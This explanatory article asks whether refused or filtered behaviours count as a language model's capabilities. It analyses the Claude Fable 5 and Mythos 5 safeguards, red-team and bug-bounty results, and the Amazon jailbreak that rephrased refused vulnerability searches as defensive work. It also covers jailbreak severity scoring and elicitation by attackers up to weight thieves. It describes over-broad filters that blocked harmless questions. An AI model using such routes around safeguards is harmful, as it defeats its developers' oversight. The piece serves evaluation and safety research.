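# Do refused and safeguarded behaviors count among a language model's capabilities?

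## Refusals, safeguards and the question of what a model can do

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has learned, and most people access them through a chat window or programming interface that a company runs. To block some answers, companies train the model to decline certain requests, put filters around it, and close the accounts of people who seem intent on misuse. Developers, testers and regulators who describe what a model "can" do have to decide whether to count the answers that users never see.

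In June 2026 a journalist typed a harmless question, "What is protein?", into Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. The system moved the conversation to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though the same question got a normal reply by the time the article appeared. Other users had the same experience with questions about mitochondria and cell membranes. Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that took over such conversations, often answered without trouble, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze* (2026). In July people complained that they could not find out how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reproduced a notice from that time, which attributed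 the problem to safeguards that were "intentionally broad right now".

It would be odd to say that Fable 5 lacked the knowledge of what protein is on the Wednesday and had acquired it by the end of the week. Yet the journalist asked plainly and could not get the answer. Whether knowledge that a user can't get by asking counts as a capability matters little for protein, but it matters a good deal for a dangerous pathogen, where it affects, among other things, how closely a company has to guard the weights.

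### What stops an answer

A model may fail to answer a question because it lacks the relevant knowledge. If a developer removes virology papers from the training text, the model will be less able to answer questions about viruses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, judge this kind of filtering effective against some capabilities, more so for whole fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. The filtered model fails however it is prompted, at least until someone with access to its weights trains it on the missing material. Developers also use "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress a skill the model already has. Bengio and colleagues report that current methods are often not robust, so an unlearned skill may be gone or only harder to elicit.

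Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it, in a later phase of training, for declining certain requests. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give several reasons to think that this leaves the underlying skill intact. Such training changes the weights little compared with earlier training, and the usual algorithms penalize large departures from the earlier model. Further training easily undoes it, and suitable prompts, called jailbreaks, get around it. The point about small changes may be weaker now, since developers do much more training after the initial phase. But people have continued to find jailbreaks, and Bengio and colleagues cite a project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Refusal training therefore mostly leaves the knowledge in the weights and changes how often it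 appears in the model's output.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system, outside the model's weights, that checks the request or the answer and blocks what it scores as dangerous. Some products then return nothing, while others, like Fable 5, hand the request to a weaker model. The original model is unchanged, so a company can bring answers back by adjusting the filter, without teaching the model anything new. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

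Companies enforce account rules by watching for signs of misuse and banning customers who show them. A ban limits who can use the model and for how long, but it doesn't change the model's weights or the answers other customers can get. Bengio and colleagues add that some misuse is hard to detect, so a patient person may keep an account for quite a while.

Filters and account rules depend on the company running the model. Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer update a filter, watch for misuse or withdraw access. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model to stop refusing or teach it new harmful skills.

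### The weights and the product

"Fable 5 can explain photosynthesis" may be a statement about a set of weights or about the deployed product, meaning the weights together with the prompts, filters, account rules and monitoring through which users reach them. Testers often don't specify which they mean. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for evaluations that start from a theory of capability, argues more broadly that most evaluations treat a score as a measure of capability without defining the term.

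Harding and Sharadin define a language model as the mathematical function determined by its architecture and learned numbers (its weights). They treat content filters and the developer's hidden instructions as conditions of the test, not as parts of the model. They conclude that if a content filter never erred, the model and filter together would be unable to produce the harmful output, but the model by itself would still be able to. They compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap, which nobody can break while it is wrapped, even though people still have the general ability to break vases.

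They acknowledge that the boundary of the model is largely a convention. Their rule of thumb is to count whatever stays fixed across all the tests as part of the model. The rule gives a different result for a customer, who can change little besides the wording of a request. The filter is then as fixed as the weights, so it counts as part of the model too.

Skills and safeguards cannot be neatly separated either, because a trained refusal is itself in the weights. Anyone counting what the weights can do must decide whether training the refusal away reveals an old ability or creates a new model that has it. Harding and Sharadin treat the retrained model as, strictly speaking, a different one, but they accept that if a skill appears after very little extra computing, this is indirect evidence that the original had it. They also suggest that the amount of computing might measure how hard the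 skill is to reach, which is useful because it turns a yes-or-no question about hidden knowledge into a question of degree.

A capability is something a system can do reliably under stated conditions, whether or not it usually does it. A propensity is what the system tends to do. Refusal training aims to change propensity, so a tester who records every refusal as an inability confuses the two. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem, that tests of models' tendencies often conflate propensity with capability or with refusal mechanisms.

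### Capability for whom

People who assess misuse already consider who is trying to get a system to show what it can do. They call this work elicitation, whether it is done by prompting, adding tools or further training, and the person or group doing it is the elicitor. Zhang quotes OpenAI's aim "to approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", and Microsoft's policy similarly ties testers' effort to such actors' resources. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the expected use of the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

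One sentence can condense this practice. It is a summary made for comparing the cases that follow, and the wording comes from none of these sources:

> System S can do task T for elicitor E if E can get S to succeed at T at or above a stated rate, using E's moves and budget.

Moves are what E may do to the system, such as rewording a request, changing a setting or retraining the weights. Budget covers time, money, computing power and skill. The stated rate is needed because without it nearly everything would count as a capability. Harding and Sharadin point out that a program that picks its words at random has some tiny chance of printing any text.

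Giving an elicitor more moves or a bigger budget never shrinks the set of tasks that the system can do for that elicitor, because the elicitor can leave the extra unused. Let M be the set of strategies that elicitor E can find and carry out within its budget, and let p(m) be the success rate that strategy m gets from system S on task T. Then S can do T for E when the largest p(m) in M is at least the stated rate r. More moves or a bigger budget can only add strategies to M, so the largest p(m) cannot fall. This holds even if a retraining run ruins the model, because the elicitor can go back to the original copy.

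The elicitors that matter for the cases, from weakest to strongest, are these:

1. The typical user asks once or twice in plain words and accepts a refusal.
2. The persistent outsider has the same ordinary account and spends days rewording requests and looking for a jailbreak.
3. The user of a programming interface has more controls. Some interfaces allow prefilling, for example, where the user writes the first words of the model's answer for it.
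4. The vetted user has an account for which the company has lifted some safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 and fewer safeguards, belongs here.
5. The weight holder has a copy of the weights, through open release, through theft or as the developer, and can run it without filters and retrain it.

The order assumes that each elicitor has at least as much time, money and skill as the one before. It can fail otherwise, since a thief who has the weights but no computers to run them on gets less from the model than a biologist with a vetted account.

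This example uses invented rates for a single task, writing a working attack on one particular software flaw. An attempt here means one full effort using everything the elicitor's budget allows.

| Elicitor | Success rate (invented) | Can S do it, if the required rate is 50%? | Can S do it, if the required rate is 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 1% | No | No |
| Persistent outsider | 30% | No | Yes |
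| Weight holder | 80% | Yes | Yes |

The typical user and the weight holder get opposite verdicts about the same weights. For the persistent outsider, the verdict changes when the required rate drops from 50% to 25%, although neither the system nor the outsider is different. No general fact about models determines which rate is right. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful behaviors, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the behavior occurs may be enough to cause concern. An office assistant that gets a spreadsheet right half the time is a poor product, but an attack that works one time in four may be good enough for an attacker who needs it to work once.

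A success rate is also incomplete without the number of tries allowed. Testers often report "pass@k", which counts a task as solved if any of k tries succeeds, and Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better fits the time and money that a given attacker can sustain. If each try has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent tries would produce at least one success about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). Tries against a safeguarded product are probably far from independent, since a classifier that has blocked a question once will tend to block it again. The attacker's account may also be shut down before the hundredth try.

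The rule about added moves also limits what a test can establish. If testers search thoroughly and fail to get a dangerous answer, their failure is evidence only about elicitors with fewer moves and smaller budgets. If they succeed, weaker elicitors may still fail. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* builds a method on this point. A "red team" of testers stands in for the human adversary, and the test is informative to the extent that the team is more capable than the adversary. A hundred full-time contractors probably outclass the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, but they do not outclass the whole open-source community, which will keep finding better ways to retrain and equip a model after the test is over. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes the requirement to beat the attackers as extremely challenging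 in practice, and even more so once the weights have leaked or the developer has published them, because attackers are then in nearly the same position as the testers.

### Three candidate answers

One could count everything the weights can produce as a capability. That would include protein, along with whatever the model could do if it didn't refuse. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* leans this way in asking for practices that "uncover the full range of what models can be used to achieve". This definition suits anyone who worries about theft or open release, since the company's filters don't come with the weights. It also stays the same when a company adjusts a filter. However, with enough data and computing, someone who holds the weights can teach the model things it never learned before, so "can produce" could cover almost anything unless somebody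 limits how much data and computing the retraining may use.

One could instead count only what the product delivers to a typical user, since that is what customers pay for. On this view, Fable 5 could not explain protein on the Wednesday but could a little later. The result depends on who is eliciting the behavior. In the invented example, the persistent outsider gets a working attack out of the same product in 30% of attempts.

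Alternatively, one could say that a model "can" do something only when also stating for which elicitor and how often. This handles both the protein question and the software attack, but it gives no single list of what a model can do. It also requires a description of the elicitor, and developers vary in how well they provide one. Of the twelve whose safety policies Zhang surveyed in April 2026, three (Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia) described no actor for chemical, biological or cyber misuse, and others used only labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". The developer Magic came closest to specifying both the elicitor and the rate. One threshold in its policy describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing, trying to break critical infrastructure, but it gives the required rate only as "a substantial chance".

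## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one set of weights, two statements of capability

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations that defend important software, and kept it from everyone else because it was so good at hacking. On June 9 the company released a model of the same class to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It released a single set of weights as two products, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The first partners were the members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders of critical software.

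Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are names for sets of settings applied to the same weights, and Anthropic uses the names loosely. In its launch post, Anthropic promised some biologists a version with the biology safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards still in place. It called this version Fable 5 in one paragraph and Mythos 5 in another.

### How a blocked request reaches another model

Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI systems, and "distillation" (using a model's answers to train a rival model). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report released with the model, explains how the cybersecurity safeguard works. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity on every request. When it flags a request, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system blocks or allows the request based on both results.

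When a request to Fable 5 is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Through the API, a blocked request fails with a coded reason unless the developer has turned on the fallback. Anthropic wrote at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

The safeguard on AI development was hidden at first. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, quoted the original description in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Fable 5 was to give weaker help on such requests without telling the user, by altering the prompt or the model's internal workings. After an outcry, Anthropic replaced this with a visible fallback within two days of the launch. A hidden safeguard makes capabilities especially hard to count, because a tester who gets a poor answer and no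 notice will conclude that the model is poor. A visible fallback causes a milder problem. Lambert pointed out that the public won't necessarily get the scores in the launch table, since Opus 4.8 will answer some of the prompts.

### The two statements

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model", and better than all but the most skilled human experts. It also says that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities".

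These claims contradict each other if "Fable 5" means the weights, so Anthropic evidently meant the product. It justified the second claim by saying that it had launched Fable 5 with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model.

The *System Card* shows how much the choice between the two readings matters in practice. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 with safeguards off. In one test, the model received a set of known Firefox crashes and had to turn one into a working attack. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. For this kind of work, falling back to Opus 4.8 removes most of the ability. The gap is much smaller on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a description. Mythos 5 scored 83.8% there and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. So "no unique capabilities" still leaves a user whose request falls back with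 a fairly strong hacking model, subject to Opus 4.8's own safeguards.

Anthropic published no comparable scores for Fable 5. It argued that the classifiers fire consistently on such tests, so Fable 5 would score almost the same as Opus 4.8, and concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift over the older model. On ExploitBench, which asks models to attack 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. This is good evidence of how the safeguards respond to someone who asks plainly. But Anthropic noted under a similar chart in the launch post that nobody in the runs shown there had tried to evade the safeguards.

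The second statement is therefore true for a typical user but false for a Glasswing partner or anyone who steals the weights. Anthropic takes theft seriously in the case of biology, writing in the *System Card* that a determined attempt by a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded abilities. For a persistent outsider with an ordinary account, the second statement is true only if the safeguards hold.

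### How far the testers got

To test the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic wrote a set of realistic attack tasks that its older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete. This was sensible because if a tester failed to get a task done, the cause was probably the safeguards rather than a lack of skill in the model. But a success shows only that a tester got past the safeguards to work of roughly the older models' standard, not how much of Mythos 5's extra ability testers could use.

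These are the main results from the *System Card*:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single attack questions, then some multi-step attack work |
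| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One Firefox attack and some simpler tasks, none universal |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns a run | 5% of short tasks |

At launch Anthropic summarized the bug bounty as over 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. Most of that testing was on Opus 4.8 with a nearly identical set of defenses, though CyberScoop reported it as 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5. Anthropic also acknowledged that participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which real attackers would try to do.

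AISI's result is the most informative one, partly because AISI wrote its own summary. In a few hours, its team built a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After roughly two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task. When Fable 5 came out, the team was still working on getting the model to complete long tasks reliably. AISI cautioned that the hours it spent don't measure how robust the safeguards are compared with others, because it was adapting its methods as it went.

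A different outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and got no harmful single answers. The two results are probably consistent, because a classifier can be trained on jailbreaks that are already public, whereas AISI's specialists made a new one. Anthropic expected the classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This claim specifies who is attacking and for how long, so it is much easier to check than a claim about what Fable 5 can do in general.

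Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have broken Fable 5. In response to one such public claim, Anthropic said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information available in public sources, according to SecurityWeek. Getting past the model's trained refusals does not switch off the classifiers, and with a fallback model in place, an attacker has to check which model wrote an answer before claiming success.

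Outsiders can do this kind of testing only if the developer cooperates. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong) reports that AISI did not get the successor, Mythos 5.1, before its release.

### The Amazon report and the suspension

Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon researchers stress-testing Fable 5 in the days after its launch found what they documented as a jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was soon in contact with White House officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), which relayed Wall Street Journal reporting.

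On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. Before the order, its chief executive Dario Amodei had argued to officials that the bypass was narrow, according to a Politico account that Fortune (2026) repeated in a separate article. A source close to the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a security threat. Anthropic publicly called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

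The order also covered Mythos 5, even though a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave Mythos 5 users nothing new, since their version already lacked those safeguards. Whatever the officials' reasoning was, the order is consistent with the view that the danger lies in the weights, which both products use.

Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and has set up bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert to have done so. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security problems, using both code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but it responded to an ordinary request for defensive work on the same code. The researchers then turned its output, by hand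 and in several steps, into scripts that test whether a repair works.

Kahn (2026) reported that Moussouris found the technique easy and thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She rejected the word "bypass" because finding, fixing and testing are defenders' everyday work. Anthropic's description sounds somewhat more serious. It said that the model had identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one. Both accounts may well describe the same scripts, because a script that checks whether a repair works usually has to try the attack. A defender can use such a script to test a fix, but it can also show an attacker how to exploit the flaw.

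Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Senator Mark Warner publicly questioned whether security was the motive, given what he called the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic". Less is known about the government's side. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company of "significant progress" in their talks, and the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations the same day. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

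### What the weaker models could do

Anthropic's main defense was that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It gave the material from the Amazon report to other models, and many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found them. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities".

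Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to get its product back on sale, though the results fit Moussouris's view that any capable model will do this sort of work. If the results are accurate, the comparison supports the claim that the leak added little danger, but not the claim that Fable 5 was unable to find vulnerabilities for users. Fable 5 found them for people with ordinary skill at writing requests, after its safeguards had blocked it from doing so. On the account of capability used here, the product could do this for a persistent outsider in June 2026.

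The comparison also leaves open whether the same request would have released Mythos-level work. The researchers used flaws that they already knew about and that were apparently easy, since a small model could handle the exploit. A test that every model passes cannot separate a strong model from a weak one, so someone would need to try the request on code with a difficult flaw that weaker models miss. The request might release Mythos-level work there, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and a better model will find more of them. But the classifiers check the output as well as the request, and more dangerous work might have triggered them.

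Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behavior in the report. It says the classifier now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the public source for both the figure and the Center's assessment. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't measure how often the safeguards would block requests that no one has thought of yet.

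The product could do somewhat less in July than in June. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* said the return came with added limitations. In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". By her argument, this was unavoidable because no filter can stop attackers from using bug fixing without also stopping defenders.

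### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's explanation of why the Amazon finding was a small one depends on how it sets its classifiers. Requests about computer security range from plainly harmless to plainly criminal, and a classifier will make mistakes near wherever the line between them is set. Anthropic therefore sets the line well toward the harmless end and blocks a band of requests that are probably fine. It calls this band the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

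A minor jailbreak gets a request past the line, but only into the safety margin or sometimes slightly beyond it, into ambiguous territory. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to produce only one specific dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviors. Anthropic put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5, including Amazon's, in the minor category and said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal one.

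The word "minor" can mislead someone counting capabilities. It describes how harmful the released behavior is, so a minor jailbreak may still reveal that the product does something its maker meant to block. The scheme also conflates how harmful the behaviors are with how many are released. It has no obvious place for a trick that releases a great deal of mostly harmless work. Amazon's researchers may have used a trick of that kind, if Moussouris is right that they had simply asked for normal defensive help.

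A universal jailbreak would matter most, because it would give whoever had it something close to Mythos 5, apart from any loss of skill the jailbreak caused. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule jailbreaks out. Resilient Cyber cites a stronger claim, a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If that is right, an elicitor with unlimited time could always get something past the filter. The proof does not establish how long the search would take, which is most of what matters for a real attacker. Anthropic's stated goal is to make the search slow and costly enough for the company to notice.

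### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

On June 30 Anthropic also proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on a fuller draft on July 4. In this version Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four criteria and combines the scores into a level from 0 to 4. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if the formula seems to miss something, but may not lower it.

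**Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would rate as serious. A jailbreak that lets a model find it today rates zero because every scanner detects it. Anthropic notes that the model's behavior is the same in both cases and only the baseline has changed.

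Let p be the best success rate an attacker can reach on a task with the jailbroken model, and q the best rate the same attacker can reach with everything else available. Whether the model can do the task depends only on p, while capability gain depends on how far p exceeds q. Suppose p stays at 90% while q rises from 5% to 95%. The gain disappears, but the model's ability does not change. Despite its name, capability gain measures added danger, and a low score is no evidence that a model lacks a skill.

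Anthropic uses the same comparison to decide what Fable 5 should block. It wants the classifiers to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and is less concerned about those they can. As other models improve, more of what Fable 5 is able to do will be permitted.

**Breadth** is the number of different targets and kinds of attack for which one technique works. It comes closest to a count of capabilities because it measures how many tasks one technique adds to what an attacker can do. It can still undercount, since an attacker with ten narrow jailbreaks may be able to do as many tasks as an attacker with one broad jailbreak, though obtaining ten takes more work.

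**Ease of weaponization** measures how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. In the terms used for elicitors, it describes the budget required. A jailbreak that works the first time gives the capability to nearly anybody, not just to experts in prompting who can retry hundreds of times.

**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores 0, and a public one gets the maximum score. If capability is defined by who is eliciting it, publishing a jailbreak can therefore give thousands of people a capability overnight, without any change to the model or its safeguards. This odd result seems wrong as a description of the model, though right for judging misuse.

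Resilient Cyber criticizes the framework for repeating the faults of CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that the security industry uses for software flaws. CVSS doesn't consider whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine matters, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using it to set repair deadlines. A jailbreak score similarly leaves out where the model is used, although the same jailbreak is far more serious in a system that can change live infrastructure by itself than in a customer service chatbot. Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent body to own the scale, because it thinks companies should not grade the failures of their own products. It suggests adding the scale to AIVSS, a scoring system for AI flaws from the security nonprofit OWASP, and discloses that its writer is a founding member of that project. Anthropic calls its proposal an early draft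 and has asked for criticism.

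## A philosophical test: would the model succeed if it tried?

Fable 5 refused to look for security problems in Amazon's test code, then found them when the researchers asked for ordinary defensive work. Its refusal was therefore weak evidence of what it could do. Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability explains why. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Most of their paper tries to make this precise for a program that may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense, using tools from a long philosophical debate about human abilities.

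### The orthodox definition and what it lets in

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin misjudges a vase in a dark room, he still has the ability. Cognitive scientists call his lasting ability competence and what he does on a given occasion performance, which also depends on conditions such as lighting. Language models' performance is likewise very sensitive to conditions. Solved examples in the prompt, an instruction to reason step by step or a jailbreak can all raise a model's score. Harding and Sharadin think that in all these cases the ability stays the same and only the method of eliciting it changes.

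They suggest that most people who test models already work with a definition that allows for this, which they call the orthodox one. In plain words:

> A model can do a task if it does the task reliably, over many queries, under at least one set of background conditions.

A query is one instance of the task, such as the numbers 23 and 34 if the task is addition. The background conditions are everything else in the test, including the wording that turns the query into a prompt. Success under one set of conditions is enough, so refusals under other conditions, however many, don't show that the model lacks the capability.

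The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin's random program, UNIFORM, picks each token (a word or piece of a word) without regard to its input. With a vocabulary of, say, 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM would print any given ten-token answer about once in 10^47 tries. It would be silly to say that it can do the tasks those answers solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, similarly sets two thresholds on the success rate. If the rate is below ε, which is vanishingly small, the task is out of the model's reach. If the rate is at least δ, the model can do the task, and this higher threshold excludes "lucky guesses".

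Reliability doesn't exclude every kind of accident, though. A chat model given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" will print the correct sum without adding anything. The orthodox definition doesn't limit how a tester turns queries into prompts, so a tester could work out every sum beforehand and write the result into the prompt. The model would then get every sum right and would count as able to add under that definition. Harding and Sharadin call such conditions gerrymandered.

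They also give examples from real research. The language model BERT did well on tests of logical inference largely by following three crude rules, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. GPT-4 had memorized much of a standard set of cause-and-effect questions. Someone could make the same mistake with a jailbreak. If the attacker's prompt already contains most of a dangerous procedure, a fluent answer may show only that the model can copy.

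### A test for trying

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model can do a task if, under at least one set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across queries whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. They call being directed at a task in this sense "trying", but they don't claim that models have intentions.

To find out whether an output was directed at a task, a tester can change the input and see what happens. The output should change when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. For 23 + 34, one would expect these results:

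| Prompt | After changing 23 to 24 | After writing "plus" for "+" | Was the model adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain question | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| The question, with an order to output 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| The question, with an order to output a random number from 50 to 60 | Any number in the range | Any number in the range | No |

The output doesn't have to be correct. A model that answers 56, then 57 after the change, is probably trying to add and doing it badly.

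Harding and Sharadin list several limits of this test. It can't separate two skills that always lead to the same behavior. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be nothing irrelevant to alter. And the best explanation of an output may depend on what happens inside the model, in which case a tester would have to examine that too.

### Why a refusal drops out

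The definition leads to a procedure for testing:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and write many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Run the queries under each set.
4. Throw out the outputs that fail a test for trying, which the tester must have chosen in advance.
5. Credit the model with the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the outputs that are left.

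Suppose a tester has 100 short programs and asks a model to find a flaw in each. The model answers one request with "I can't help with that", then gives the same answer when the tester swaps in another program. The output stays the same despite a change that matters to the task, so step 4 removes it. A more specific refusal, such as "I can't look for flaws in this login form", would be harder to classify because it changes with the program. The tester could then repair only the flaw, and if the refusal stayed the same, it wasn't a report on the flaw.

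Here are some invented results for the whole set:

| Conditions | Refusals | Attempts | Flaws found | Success over all 100 | Success over attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 90 | 10 | 8 | 8% | 80% |
| Jailbreak | 20 | 80 | 60 | 60% | 75% |

The ordinary score rises from 8% to 60%, which looks like a big gain in skill. But the ordinary score is a product of two rates, leaving aside successes by accident:

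P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

The jailbreak raises the first rate from 0.10 to 0.80 and barely changes the second. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, it changes the conditions but not the ability. On their account, refusal training mainly lowers the first rate, while asking a model to reason step by step affects the second. They also note that one well-known way of scoring jailbreaks measures only the first rate, because it counts any "reasonable attempt" as a success. The 75% in the example assumes that the jailbreak barely reduces the model's skill, and only an experiment can show whether that is true of a real jailbreak.

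The 80% success rate for the plain request is also somewhat unreliable. Eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The ten programs the model agreed to examine may also have been the simplest or most innocent-looking. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming much about a task that a model attempts only on a narrow range of queries. The jailbreak provides better evidence in this example because it gets the model to attempt most of the set.

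*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a machine-learning paper, instead says that a capability is present when a model's average performance across a range of queries and prompts is well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. The result then depends largely on which prompts are chosen. If 95 prompts in 100 are plain requests and five are jailbreaks, the example model averages 10.6%, and its refusals look like inability. Harding and Sharadin's test depends only on performance under the best set of conditions, so adding more plain requests makes no difference.

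### When only the user's choices may vary

A customer can't switch off the developer's filter or edit the hidden instructions. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin define a narrower, "deployment-specific" ability. The tester holds fixed everything the developer controls and varies only what the user controls, which in a web application is normally just the wording of the prompt. The queries should be ones that could come up in real use, and so should the changes the tester makes to check whether the model is trying.

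Suppose the company puts the example model behind a filter that blocks every answer naming a flaw. The model has the general ability, since it finds flaws in 75% of its attempts without the filter. It lacks the deployment-specific ability, because no wording gets a flaw through to a user. If somebody then discovers a wording that gets past the filter nearly every time, the model gains the deployment-specific ability, even though its weights haven't changed.

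A model can also have the deployment-specific skill without the general one, for example if it has memorized the answers to every question its customers ask. Similarly, Kevin could keep a job for years with an auctioneer who sold only vases Kevin had seen before.

If a tester discards blocked answers along with refusals, a filter that blocks 99 of 100 good answers will never count against the product, which could get a perfect score on the one answer left. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a model behind a perfect filter lacks the deployment-specific ability, so they must be counting blocked answers as failures. But they still discard the model's own refusals. Two products could therefore withhold the same answers equally often and get opposite verdicts because one company trained the model to refuse and the other added a separate filter. That seems wrong for a verdict about what customers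 can get. Harding and Sharadin partly address this by suggesting that testers report how often a model tries as well as whether it succeeds.

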